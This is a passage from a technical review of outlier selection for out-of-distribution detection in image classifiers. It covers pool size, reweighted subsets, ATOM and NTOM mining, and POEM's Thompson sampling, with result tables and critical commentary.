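| Softmax confidence | No | 66.95 | 23.40 |
| Energy score | No | 58.41 | 13.74 |
| ODIN | No | 56.48 | 9.45 |
| Energy margin | Yes | 36.52 | 10.04 |
| OE, random outliers | Yes | 23.78 | 4.13 |
| DOS | Yes | 20.71 | 3.41 |

Pretraining helped more than outliers did in this test. ODIN on CLIP, with no outliers, missed fewer than half as many images as the best method trained from scratch. Combining pretraining with outliers worked better still. OE on CLIP missed 4.13%, compared with 13.74% for the energy score and 9.45% for ODIN.

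ODIN is the fairer comparison because it was the best method without outliers that Jiang and colleagues tried on CLIP. It did slightly better than the energy margin loss, so outliers don't necessarily help with every loss. On the network trained from scratch, the best method without outliers was the ReAct score, which missed 31.43%. The CLIP comparison doesn't include ReAct, so the true advantage of outliers may be smaller.

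DOS lowered OE's miss rate on CLIP by 0.72 points, a reduction of about 17%, compared with about 13% on the network trained from scratch. Better selection may still be worthwhile with a pretrained model, although a difference of 0.72 points is small enough to need repeated runs to confirm. Neither study varied the number of outliers for CLIP, so it is still unclear how many a pretrained model needs.

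### Finding where more images stop helping

A builder can find out how many outliers are enough by training with sets of increasing size. The main difficulty is keeping the variety of outliers constant as the sets grow.

1. Set aside near and far validation images that come from neither the pool nor the final test. Train three times without outliers to get a baseline.
2. Sort the pool into about 50 broad kinds, by label or by clustering. Draw sets of 250, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 images, with equal numbers of each kind. Even the smallest set then has five images of every kind.
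3. Train three times with each set, using a new random draw each time. Keep the number of training steps and the number of outliers per batch the same throughout, so that the smaller sets simply repeat their images more often.
4. Stop when four times as many images no longer give a clear improvement on either the near or the far validation images. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, the standard error of the difference between two averages of three runs is about 0.65 points, and a clear improvement is one of at least 1.3 points.
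5. Keep that number of images and vary the kinds, for example 5, 15 and 50. Try several random choices of kinds at each step, since one useful kind can make a small selection look better than it usually would be.

FPR95 is worth recording alongside AUROC, because halving the pool raised POEM's FPR95 by two thirds while its AUROC barely changed. The test also needs repeating if the builder later switches from random outliers to hard ones, because NTOM kept improving at pool sizes where random selection had stopped improving.

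If the curve is flat and even the smallest set clearly beats the baseline, the builder already has enough images. If the curve is flat and even the largest set is no better than the baseline, as may happen when ImageNet photographs are the outliers for a detector of damaged screws, more images from the same pool are unlikely to help, and the builder needs a different source.

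## Selecting hard outliers by the model's own score

A classifier soon learns to reject most of a large outlier pool. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with an added reject class, using random Tiny Images as outliers. After 30 of the 100 epochs, they scored 400,000 random images from the pool, and most had a reject probability close to 1. The scores became more concentrated near 1 as training continued. Such images have little further effect because the size of an outlier's gradient on the reject logit is one minus its reject probability. An image scored at 0.99 has a gradient only a fiftieth as large as one scored at 0.5.

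Outlier mining uses the current model to find outlier images that can still improve it. The idea comes from object detection, where background patches far outnumber objects. Chen and colleagues trace it to face detection in the 1990s, when researchers added background patches that the detector had mistaken for faces to their training sets. Outlier exposure originally used randomly drawn outliers. The first methods to mine for them used greedy selection, which ranks outliers by the model's score alone.

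### Choosing a compact subset once

A full pool can be tens of times larger than the labelled set, so it takes a lot of storage and compute to use. In *Background Data Resampling for Outlier-Aware Classification*, Li and Vasconcelos (2020) looked for a small subset that would work as well as the whole pool. Their pool was the 1.28 million images of ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes, which they had found better than Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 (an average AUPR of 95.06% against 89.45%). Ming and colleagues later found the opposite, using different tests and another training schedule.

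The method gives each of the M images in the pool a weight, and replaces the outlier term of the OE loss with a weighted average:

L_out = (w_1 × loss_1 + … + w_M × loss_M) / (w_1 + … + w_M)

Here loss_i measures how far the classifier's output on image i is from uniform, and is zero when all the probabilities are equal.

Li and Vasconcelos found that choosing the weights to minimise the total loss stops making progress after a few steps. This is the obvious objective, since the subset is supposed to produce a good classifier, but it moves the weight to images on which the classifier is already unsure. Those images have almost no loss left to reduce, so the classifier and the weights barely change.

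They therefore made the weights work against the classifier:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled images and set every weight to 1.
2. Compute the classification loss and the weighted outlier loss.
3. Adjust the classifier slightly to reduce the classification loss plus α times the outlier loss, with α = 0.5.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to increase the outlier loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
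6. Keep image i with probability min(1, γ × M × w_i / (sum of all weights)), where γ is the share of the pool to keep.

In step 4, an image gains weight if its loss is above the current weighted average and loses weight if its loss is below it. The classifier improves most on the images with the most weight, so weight then shifts to other images. The final weights therefore reflect how hard each image was over the whole run rather than at one moment. If γ is 10%, an image of average weight has a 10% chance of being selected, and one with at least ten times the average weight is certain to be selected.

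The table shows FPR95 by the 2018 convention, which is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as outliers. Each figure is an average over six test sets: two kinds of random noise, textures, house numbers and two collections of scenes.

| Known classes | No outliers | Full pool | Random 10% | Reweighted 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31.45 | 2.21 | 2.85 | 1.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.81 | 8.51 | 11.08 | 6.40 |
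| Tiny ImageNet | 62.41 | 3.77 | 8.17 | 1.25 |

The reweighted subset beat the full pool in every row, though the result on CIFAR-10 is closer to a draw because the full pool had a slightly higher AUPR (95.06% against 94.16%). Selection mattered more when the subset was smaller. With 10% of the pool, the AUPR on CIFAR-100 was 83.75% for the reweighted subset and 76.17% for a random one. With 1% of the pool, or about 12,800 images, the figures were 80.54% and 63.84%.

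The selected classes, however, show that the method finds contamination, meaning images of known classes, at least as readily as it finds true hard outliers. For CIFAR-10, the five ImageNet classes that gained the most were sorrel horses, tabby cats, Egyptian cats, airliners and convertibles. Horses, cats, airplanes and automobiles are all CIFAR-10 classes, although Li and Vasconcelos describe the selected classes as semantically close to the known ones. For CIFAR-100, the list included tigers and three kinds of spider, and CIFAR-100 has classes for both tigers and spiders.

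This did no visible harm in the tests, probably because of how they were set up. The classifier may have distinguished CIFAR's cats from ImageNet's by differences in how the two datasets were resized. All the familiar test images came from the same source as the labelled data, so the results don't show whether the detector would reject a new cat photograph from somewhere else. The problem could be worse for Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 classes all come from ImageNet. Anyone using this method should first remove known classes by label, then check which classes gained weight.

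Learning the weights requires training on the whole pool, so the method saves effort only if the subset is reused. Li and Vasconcelos tested this by reusing weights learned with one network on CIFAR-100.

| New task | Random 1% | Reused weights, 1% | Weights learned for the task, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with DenseNet | 66.96 | 75.81 | 76.93 |
| CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 | 74.46 | 76.97 | 78.28 |
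| CIFAR-10, same network | 91.54 | 94.12 | 94.50 |
| Tiny ImageNet, same network | 83.68 | 94.82 | 93.10 |

These figures are AUPR in percent. The reused weights did much better than random selection, and either nearly matched new weights or beat them. Li and Vasconcelos suggest that a single set of outliers might eventually work for any classifier. That goes well beyond the evidence, since all three datasets consist mostly of everyday objects and animals, and the hard outliers for a leaf classifier might be quite different.

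### ATOM, line by line

A fixed subset can't adapt as the classifier changes. *ATOM*, short for Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining, makes a new selection before every epoch:

1. Draw N images at random from the pool.
2. Compute each image's OOD score, which is the probability of the reject class.
3. Sort the images from the lowest score to the highest, so that the hardest come first.
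4. Skip the first q × N images and take the next n.
5. Train for one epoch on the labelled images and these n outliers, then go back to step 1.

For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set N to 400,000, n to 100,000 and q to 0.125. The algorithm therefore skips the 50,000 hardest candidates, trains on ranks 50,001 to 150,000 and leaves out the 250,000 easiest. This gives two selected outliers per labelled image, the same ratio they used for standard OE.

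For CIFAR-100, q is 0.5, so the model trains on the candidates ranked 200,001 to 300,000. This range excludes the hardest half of the candidates as well as the easiest quarter, so "hard outlier mining" is a misleading name for what the algorithm does on this dataset.

The parameter q sets a position in the ranking, so it doesn't fix how hard the selected outliers are. Late in training, when most candidates score near 1, an image at rank 150,000 may already be easy. A builder can check this by recording the lowest and highest selected scores in each epoch. If even the lowest is close to 1, the selected outliers are all easy and add little to training, and a smaller q or a larger N may help.

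Scoring takes fairly little compute because it needs no gradients. ATOM took about 21 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 5 hours for OE, but most of the difference probably comes from adversarial training. ACET, an older method that also trains on deliberately altered outliers but doesn't mine for them, took 17 hours.

### Separating the mining from the adversarial training

ATOM combines mining with a defence against attackers. Before each training step, it alters half of the selected outliers to make them look as familiar as possible to the current model. A search of five small steps changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of its full range. The classifier then learns to reject the altered images, so the objective is:

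(average over labelled images of −log f_y(x)) + λ × (average over selected outliers of the largest −log f_(K+1)(x′) that the search can find)

Here f_(K+1) is the probability of the reject class and λ is 1. The other half of the outliers enter the same loss unaltered. NTOM (Natural Training with informative Outlier Mining) uses the same selection without the alterations.

Chen and colleagues compared the two parts on DenseNet with Tiny Images as the pool. The table shows the share of OOD images missed when the detector accepts 95% of familiar images. The "attacked" columns use OOD images altered in the same way but with a longer search.

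| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, random outliers | 2.65 | 44.31 | 51.50 | 70.33 |
| NTOM: mining alone | 1.87 | 99.90 | 36.94 | 99.97 |
| ATOM: both | 1.69 | 20.55 | 32.30 | 38.72 |

On ordinary CIFAR-100 tests, mining lowered the miss rate by 19.2 points when added to adversarial training, while adversarial training lowered it by only 4.6 points when added to mining. Mining alone doesn't protect against attacked images, but a builder who doesn't expect attackers could use NTOM, which mines without adversarial training, and avoid most of the extra training time.

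The comparison omits random, unaltered outliers with the same reject-class loss, which is the case such a builder needs most. Standard OE had a miss rate of 49.21% on CIFAR-100, but it uses the uniform target, so the loss could account for part of NTOM's advantage. Adversarial training may also be a poor baseline for ordinary images, since it did slightly worse than OE on them. The benefit of mining alone is in doubt because when Jiang and colleagues later re-ran NTOM with TI-300K, its miss rate was 50.2%, against 39.9% for random outliers with the same loss.

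Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. But ATOM's overall advantage over OE also appeared on a second type of network, WideResNet, where ATOM missed 30.52% on CIFAR-100 and OE missed 46.14%.

Mining didn't reduce classification accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ATOM classified 75.06% of familiar images correctly, compared with 75.05% for ordinary training. ATOM did slightly worse when the detector and classifier worked together, with the threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images. It accepted and correctly classified 72.72% of familiar images, compared with 73.87% for an ordinary classifier with softmax confidence. Softmax confidence tends to reject images that the classifier would have got wrong. ATOM's score is less closely tied to the classifier's mistakes, so it rejects more images that the classifier would have got right.

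ATOM's protection against attackers is also narrower than the table suggests. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) confirms that ATOM detects unaltered OOD images well, but reports that its performance drops sharply under a stronger attack. The drop was largest when the attacker altered familiar images to get them rejected. ATOM has no defence against this because it never trains on such images.

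### How many of the hardest outliers to skip

The table shows the results when Chen and colleagues changed only q in ATOM. The figures are again the percentages of ordinary OOD images missed, with Tiny Images as the pool.

| q | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hardest outliers) | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| 0.125 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
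| 0.75 (easiest outliers) | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

The hardest outliers were clearly the best for house numbers, but skipping some of them helped for both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-100, the hardest outliers gave the worst result.

Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to near-duplicates. CIFAR is a subset of Tiny Images, and they removed the CIFAR images, but very similar ones remained. These are concentrated at the top of the ranking. The house-number data do not overlap with the pool in this way.

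This explanation is plausible, but a rough calculation suggests it may be incomplete. Augustin and Hein estimate that about 1% of Tiny Images show CIFAR-10 classes, which would be 4,000 of the 400,000 candidates. Even if all of these were among the 100,000 hardest, they would make up only 4% of the selected outliers. If they looked just like the labelled images, the ideal classifier's confidence in a familiar class would fall from 1 to 1/1.04, or about 0.96. That is consistent with the small difference on CIFAR-10. The 17-point difference on CIFAR-100 seems to require either far more familiar images or a second cause. The hardest outliers may, for example, cover too few kinds of content. Repeating the run at q = 0 after removing the known classes from the pool would help separate the two causes.

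The same calculation suggests that q = 0.125 skips far more candidates than necessary. If 4,000 of the candidates are familiar, skipping 50,000 discards at least 46,000 true outliers, the hardest ones available. Chen and colleagues tried no values between 0 and 0.125, so the best setting for CIFAR-10 may lie in that range.

When they switched the pool to ImageNet-RC, q = 0 was the best setting for all three datasets. They again attribute this to the pool having fewer near-duplicates, but ImageNet-RC contains many cats and dogs. They argue that random 32 × 32 crops from 64 × 64 images usually leave out the familiar object, although a crop of that size will often still show part of a dog. A familiar image may do the most damage when it matches the labelled images in both style and content, because the classifier then has no way to tell them apart.

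### Choosing q in practice

Chen and colleagues chose q using 10,000 Tiny Images held out of training. They averaged the miss rate over four versions of these images: unaltered, attacked, corrupted by effects such as blur or fog, and both corrupted and attacked. On CIFAR-100, this average was lowest at q = 0.5 (62.7%, against 67.0% at q = 0.125). On the unaltered test images, however, q = 0.125 beat q = 0.5 by more than five points. The four-way average therefore suits a system that must withstand attacks, but unaltered images are a better basis for choosing q if only ordinary inputs matter.

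That alone might not have found the best value of q here. q = 0.25 did slightly better than the other values on the unaltered validation images, but no better than 0.5 on the test. Near and far validation images from outside the pool are a better guide.

Inspecting the ranking takes less compute than training with many values of q. After a few epochs, the builder can sort 400,000 candidates and view 100 images around each of several ranks, such as 1,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 50,000. A sensible first value for q is just past the point where known classes become rare. If known classes are still common far down the ranking, it's better to clean the pool than to raise q, because a large q also discards the outliers that mining is meant to find. The order changes as the model trains, so the ranking is worth checking again later.

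### When some known classes are rare

Outliers that differ from one another can get similar scores. This matters most when the labelled data are unbalanced, because a classifier tends to mistake unfamiliar images for its common classes and to reject images of its rare ones. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) adapts mining to this case. It uses TI-300K as the outlier pool and a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest.

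The method scores each outlier by the share of its known-class probability that falls on rare classes. It then sorts the candidates by score into three equal groups: outliers that resemble common classes, outliers that resemble rare classes, and neutral ones in between. The selected outliers come from all three groups for the first three quarters of training, and only from the neutral group for the last quarter.

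Adding this selection to the method's other losses lowered the share of familiar images wrongly flagged from 65.81% to 63.33% and raised accuracy from 40.11% to 41.70%. The detection gain is modest, but about four times the standard deviation between runs of the complete method (0.58 points).

Hardness may not explain this gain. Feng and colleagues describe the neutral outliers as more ambiguous and challenging, but their score leaves out the reject class, so an outlier can be neutral whether the model already rejects it with near certainty or mistakes it for a known class. The selection may help mainly by controlling the mix of outliers. A builder with unbalanced data could combine the two ideas by dropping the easiest candidates with ATOM's score and then balancing the rest between common and rare classes.

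### What the theory promises

Chen and colleagues also analysed mining in a simplified mathematical setting. Familiar images are points in d dimensions, scattered around a centre μ with standard deviation σ in each direction. When d is large, nearly all of them lie about σ√d from μ. The detector accepts every point inside a ball. Nearly all OOD points lie further out than the familiar ones, by at least σγ plus an allowance for attacks, so a larger γ means a wider gap between the two groups.

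The hard part is finding the centre of the ball, μ. The average of n familiar points differs from μ by about σ√(d/n). The detector works if this error is a small fraction of σγ, which requires n on the order of d/γ².

Informative outliers reduce the number of familiar points needed. Suppose the outliers lie on a sphere around μ, a little further out than the familiar points. The average of the familiar points then only has to be within about σγ² of μ, which takes on the order of d/γ⁴ points. The detector can correct the remaining error by moving the ball until it contains no outliers, because an off-centre ball will contain some. If d is 10,000 and γ is d^(1/8), or about 3.16, then γ² is 10 and γ⁴ is 100. The number needed falls from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

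The analysis also covers a more realistic pool, in which a small share ν is informative, another share ν consists of familiar images, and the rest is very far away. The distant outliers lie outside every reasonable ball, so they don't help to choose between balls. The familiar images lie inside the correct ball and count as errors against it. Mining solves both problems by keeping only the points whose distance from the rough centre lies between two limits. The lower limit removes the familiar images, as skipping the first qN candidates does in ATOM, and the upper limit removes the distant outliers. Chen and colleagues prove that d/γ⁴ familiar images are then again enough.

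However, the general result requires an enormous auxiliary pool, whose size must grow in proportion to exp(Cγ⁴)/ν², where C is a constant that the proof requires to be sufficiently large. In the example, γ⁴ is 100, so the exponential would be about 10^43 even if C were only 1. The pool must be so large because, in many dimensions, a slightly off-centre ball touches only a tiny part of the sphere, and it takes a great many outliers to make it likely that one lands there.

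The pool can be far smaller if the informative outliers are spread perfectly evenly over the sphere. Their average is then a good estimate of μ, so no search is necessary. The pool needs on the order of d/(ν²γ²) points, which is 100,000 in the example if a tenth of the pool is informative. A pool of that size is realistic, but photographs collected from the web are unlikely to surround the known classes so evenly.

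The theory gives a clear reason to discard both ends of the ranking, but it doesn't predict how much a real detector will gain. It is about how many familiar images are needed, and none of the experiments varied that number. It also assumes that outliers are selected once, by their distance from a fixed centre, whereas ATOM ranks them again in every epoch with a model trained on its earlier selections.

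## Selecting hard outliers while allowing for uncertainty about the boundary

Greedy selection picks the outliers closest to a single estimate of the boundary between familiar images and outliers, and that estimate may be wrong in places. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has trained on many outliers that resemble its animal classes but few that resemble its vehicles. If its boundary near the trucks is badly placed, pictures of tractors may fall deep inside the truck region, too far from the estimated boundary to be selected. The next selection will again consist mostly of animals, and the boundary near the trucks will stay wrong.

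ATOM's score is less prone to this problem because it ranks outliers by how familiar they look, which puts a tractor that resembles a truck near the top. But ATOM often skips the top of the ranking, and it ignores how much evidence supports each score. *POEM* (Posterior Sampling-based Outlier Mining) takes that evidence into account by drawing a random boundary that fits the data so far and using it to select outliers.

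### Thompson sampling

POEM's random draw comes from Thompson sampling, a method proposed in 1933 for assigning treatments in clinical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with an example that can be recast as three slot machines. The first has paid out 600 times in 1,000 plays, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy gambler keeps playing the first machine and never finds out whether the third is better.

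With Thompson sampling, the gambler keeps a posterior for each machine, which is a probability distribution over its payout rate given the results so far. Before each play, the gambler draws one rate at random from each posterior and plays the machine with the highest draw. Each machine is therefore played with the probability that it is the best, which here means the first machine 82% of the time, the third 18% and the second almost never. A gambler who experimented by picking one of the other two machines at random would waste half of those plays on the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first.

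In outlier mining, unlike in gambling, a model can score every candidate without training on it, and the builder already knows that the candidates are meant to be outliers. The builder is uncertain where the boundary lies, so POEM draws a boundary at random, just as the gambler draws payout rates.

### How POEM selects outliers

Ming and colleagues add a small linear model to the classifier and use it only to select outliers. It takes φ(x), the list of features that the network computes for image x just before its final layer, and multiplies each feature by a weight. The sum, w·φ(x), is a logit for "this is an outlier". A logit of zero means a probability of 50%, so images with a logit near zero lie close to the boundary. Each epoch has five steps:

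1. Draw the weights w at random from their posterior. For the first epoch, draw them from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero.
2. Draw 400,000 random candidates from ImageNet-RC and compute their features.
3. Give each candidate the boundary score −|w·φ(x)| and select the 50,000 with the highest scores.
4. Train the network for one epoch on the 50,000 labelled images and the selected outliers, using the energy margin loss.
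5. Add the new features of both sets to a queue that holds data from the last four epochs, and update the posterior.

The update in step 5 is a Bayesian linear regression. It fits the weights so that the logits come close to 3 for outliers and −3 for familiar images, which correspond to outlier probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. Targets of exactly 1 and 0 would require infinite logits. The posterior has an exact formula:

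A = ΦΦᵀ/σ² + Σ⁻¹

w ~ Normal(mean = A⁻¹Φy/σ², covariance = A⁻¹)

Φ has one column of features for each image in the queue, y lists the targets, σ² is the assumed variance of the noise in the targets, and Σ is the prior covariance of the weights. The weight on a combination of features varies less from draw to draw when the queue contains more evidence about that combination.

Two details in the paper could mislead someone implementing the method. It calls A the posterior covariance matrix, but the covariance is the inverse of A. It also gives the energy limits as −7 for labelled images and −25 for outliers, which look swapped. With those values, a labelled image and an outlier could both have an energy of −15 without any penalty, so the loss wouldn't separate them.

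POEM also departs from standard Thompson sampling, which uses a reward observed after each choice. Nobody can observe how close an outlier is to the true boundary, so POEM gives every selected outlier the same target of 3, even if it lies right on the boundary. Ming and colleagues argue that the method still works because new selections fall between the familiar images and the earlier outliers, which moves the boundary inward. This is plausible, but the lack of observed rewards weakens one of their reasons for choosing Thompson sampling. They cite *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), which proves a limit on how far Thompson sampling can fall short of always making the best choice. That guarantee is for problems with observed rewards, so it doesn't carry over directly.

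### An example with two features

Suppose each image has only two features, and the queue contains 100 familiar images at (−1, 0), 100 outliers at (1, 0) and a single outlier at (0, 1). If σ² is 1 and Σ is the identity matrix, A has 201 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first weight has a mean of about 3 and a standard deviation of 0.07, and the second has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The second weight is much more uncertain because only one image in the queue has a nonzero value for the second feature.

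The table shows the logits of three candidate outliers under the average weights and under two draws. In the draws, the second weight is about one standard deviation below or above its mean.

| Weights | P at (0.2, 0) | Q at (−0.9, 1) | R at (−0.2, 1) | Closest to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average: (3, 1.5) | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.9 | P |
| First draw: (3, 0.8) | 0.6 | −1.9 | 0.2 | R |
| Second draw: (3, 2.2) | 0.6 | −0.5 | 1.6 | Q |

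A greedy rule that uses the average weights selects P. Since P's second feature is zero, adding it to the queue provides no information about the second weight, and the rule selects P again in the next round. The first draw selects R instead. Adding R to the queue raises the mean of the second weight from 1.5 to about 2.2 and reduces its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.58, so the regression learns about the uncertain part of the boundary. In practice, even a greedy rule would eventually stop selecting P, because training also changes the features.

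Q shows a weakness of the boundary score. Its logit under the average weights is −1.2, so the regression misclassifies it as a familiar image. ATOM would rank Q hardest of the three, but the boundary score ranks it last because its logit is furthest from zero. Ranking such images last can help when the pool is contaminated, since a real dog in a CIFAR-10 outlier pool should also get a strongly negative logit and stay out of the selection. But the score can't distinguish that dog from an outlier that the model confidently misclassifies. A wide posterior gives such outliers some chance of selection.

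### Detection results, accuracy and cost

Ming and colleagues tested POEM on the usual six test collections, with ImageNet-RC as the pool. Compared with random selection using the same energy loss, POEM lowered the average miss rate by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 points on CIFAR-100. POEM's results are averaged over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.56 and 1.16 points. If random selection varies about as much from run to run, both gains are more than five standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

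Two other groups have repeated the comparison with ImageNet-RC, Jiang and colleagues for CIFAR-100 and Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024) for both CIFAR datasets. The second group's paper, *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also tests ImageNet-1K, with ImageNet-21K as the pool.

| Known classes | Source | Missed, random | Missed, POEM | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, POEM |
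|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ming and colleagues | 4.62 | 2.54 | 92.92 | 93.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hofmann and colleagues | 3.73 | 2.28 | 91.32 | 89.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ming and colleagues | 19.25 | 15.14 | 72.39 | 73.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Jiang and colleagues | 9.4 | 6.9 | 72.7 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hofmann and colleagues | 14.86 | 11.76 | 69.07 | 66.38 |
| ImageNet-1K | Hofmann and colleagues | 51.60 | 50.74 | 75.64 | 75.66 |

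POEM's improvement on CIFAR has held up well. It missed fewer images in all five comparisons, by 39% to 45% on CIFAR-10 and 21% to 27% on CIFAR-100, but did worse than random selection when Jiang and colleagues used TI-300K as the pool.

On ImageNet-1K, POEM made almost no difference. Training lasted only four epochs, so POEM updated its posterior only a few times, and it made its first selection with weights that had not yet been fitted to any data. POEM may therefore add little to a short fine-tuning run.

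The averages also understate the differences on the more informative tests. In the CIFAR experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, both random selection and POEM missed none of the resized LSUN and iSUN images, probably because resizing left traces in them. Over the other four collections, POEM lowered the miss rate on CIFAR-100 from 22.3% to 17.6%, a gain of 4.6 points, compared with 3.1 points over all six.

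The CIFAR-100 model that Ming and colleagues released missed 12.06%, well below their five-run average of 15.14%. The average is the better guide to what a new run will achieve. More than two thirds of the released model's misses come from one collection, which the paper lists as cropped LSUN, with 49.85% missed. The paper gives 5.92% for Places365. The two labels are probably swapped, since both later groups found Places365 harder.

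POEM's effect on accuracy is less clear. In the original experiments, it classified familiar images slightly better than random selection with the same loss, but slightly worse than ordinary training, which reached 94.39% on CIFAR-10 and 74.05% on CIFAR-100. Hofmann and colleagues found that POEM was less accurate than random selection, by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. They used a different network (ResNet-18) and the same training settings for every method, which may not have suited POEM. A builder should measure accuracy as well as detection before adopting POEM.

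POEM takes 10.3 hours to train, about twice as long as random selection with the energy loss (5.0 hours). NTOM, the greedy method, takes 7.4 hours. POEM is still a better use of extra training time than tripling the number of random outliers, which barely helps.

Stopping the mining and posterior updates partway through training, while continuing to train the network, reduced POEM's running time to 7.9 hours. AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 97.79% to 97.33%. Ming and colleagues call this loss marginal, but it is about two fifths of POEM's gain over random selection, which scored 96.68%. They don't report FPR95 for the shorter run, and it may have changed more than AUROC did.

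### What the theorem proves

Ming and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of the problem. The features of familiar images form a round Gaussian cloud centred at μ, and those of the auxiliary outliers form a cloud of the same size centred at −μ. The classifier reverses the sign of each outlier's features, averages them with the features of the familiar images, and uses the result as the direction that separates the two groups. Ming and colleagues prove that if the selected outliers are close to the true boundary on average, the classifier's error rate is very likely to stay below a limit, which falls as the outliers get closer to the boundary.

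The theorem measures errors on new points from the same two clouds, so for outliers it applies to the auxiliary distribution and not directly to unfamiliar images from elsewhere. In an appendix, Ming and colleagues sketch an extension that lets the test cloud shift a limited distance from the auxiliary one, but they don't complete the derivation. The test images must still resemble the auxiliary outliers, which leaves out much of the practical problem because, as Li and colleagues point out, the features separating familiar from unfamiliar images vary between test collections.

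The theorem also compares outliers near the boundary only with outliers slightly further away, not with random ones, which work better in this model. A typical outlier lies near −μ, so reversing its sign gives a point near μ, which strengthens the average in the direction of μ. An outlier on the boundary adds nothing in that direction but adds just as much noise in the others.

The size of this effect can be calculated. Let r be the length of μ divided by the standard deviation of each cloud, and suppose there are n familiar images and n outliers, each with d features. The distance from the centre of each cloud to the classifier's boundary, in standard deviations, is approximately:

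- with random outliers, r²/√(r² + d/(2n))
- with outliers on the true boundary, r²/√(r² + 2d/n)

If r is 3 and there are ten times as many features as images of each kind, these distances are 2.4 and 1.7. The classifier then misclassifies about 0.8% of new points with random outliers and 4.7% with boundary outliers.

This doesn't undermine POEM's experimental results, because a network trained with the energy margin loss doesn't average its training points. The loss ignores outliers that already have high enough energy, so the hard ones matter most. But the theorem doesn't explain why POEM beats random selection. It also assumes the builder has already found outliers near the boundary, so it doesn't show whether Thompson sampling finds them faster than greedy selection.

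### Does the random draw matter?

Ming and colleagues attribute POEM's advantage over NTOM to a better balance between exploration and exploitation. In their closest test of this explanation, they trained POEM with NTOM's reject-class loss. On CIFAR-100, NTOM missed 19.96%, POEM with the same loss missed 17.11%, and POEM with the energy loss missed 15.14%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 4.38%, 2.81% and 2.54%. Changing the selection method therefore helped more than changing the loss on both datasets.

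However, this test changes two parts of the selection method at once. NTOM selects the outliers that look most familiar, whereas POEM selects those closest to the boundary and also draws that boundary at random. The paper doesn't report a run of POEM with the average weights, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the random draw.

The draw may not matter much, because the queue holds 200,000 images, which leaves little uncertainty about the weights. Averaged over the queue, the variance of an image's logit is at most σ² times the number of features divided by the number of images. With 400 features and a σ of 1, the standard deviation is at most about 0.045, while the two targets are 6 apart. Two draws would then rank most candidates in nearly the same order, and only candidates unlike the images in the queue would move much.

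The posterior may also be too confident. The regression on network features comes from *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018), which found it robust and easy to tune compared with other approximations. Riquelme and colleagues recomputed the features of all their training data after each network update. POEM's queue avoids this work, but some of its features come from versions of the network that are up to four epochs old. The regression also loses what it learned from images that have left the queue. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, which *Deep Neural Linear Bandits* (2019) aims to overcome. Riquelme and colleagues warn that a poor posterior can lead to poor choices, which then produce poor data for the next posterior.

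Later methods have mostly replaced the posterior. Jiang and colleagues select hard outliers from many clusters instead, and Feng and colleagues returned to the classifier's own probabilities in 2025. Hopfield Boosting, by Hofmann and colleagues, compares each candidate's features with those of 50,000 familiar images and 50,000 outliers to estimate the probability p that the candidate is an outlier. It then samples candidates with probability proportional to p(1 − p), so a candidate with p = 0.5 is about five times as likely to be selected as one with p = 0.95.

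On CIFAR-10, Hopfield Boosting missed 0.92% of unfamiliar images, compared with 2.28% for POEM. Much of this advantage comes from its new loss, since random selection with that loss missed only 1.46%. Weighted selection therefore reduced misses by 37%, about the same as the 39% reduction POEM achieved with the energy loss in the same set of experiments. The comparison isn't exact because the losses differ, but it suggests that most of POEM's benefit comes from focusing on the boundary and that a posterior isn't essential.

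*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) keeps POEM's selection method but questions whether the pool is large enough to contain outliers all along the boundary. Thompson sampling can explore only the images in the pool, so the paper alters the selected outliers to reach areas that the pool doesn't cover. It reports that this improves POEM's results overall.

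A builder can check whether the random draw affects which outliers are selected by drawing two sets of weights from the same posterior and selecting 50,000 outliers with each from the same candidates. If the two selections are almost identical, the average weights will probably work just as well. A larger σ² or a shorter queue would widen the posterior, but the extra exploration is useful only if it improves detection on validation images from outside the pool.

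## Selecting outliers from every cluster of the pool

Selecting outliers by difficulty alone can yield only a few kinds of image. If a classifier is currently worst at striped textures, most of the hardest candidates will show stripes. *DOS* (Diverse Outlier Sampling; Jiang et al., posted 2023, ICLR 2024) groups the candidates into clusters of similar images and takes the hardest one from each.

### How uneven greedy selection is

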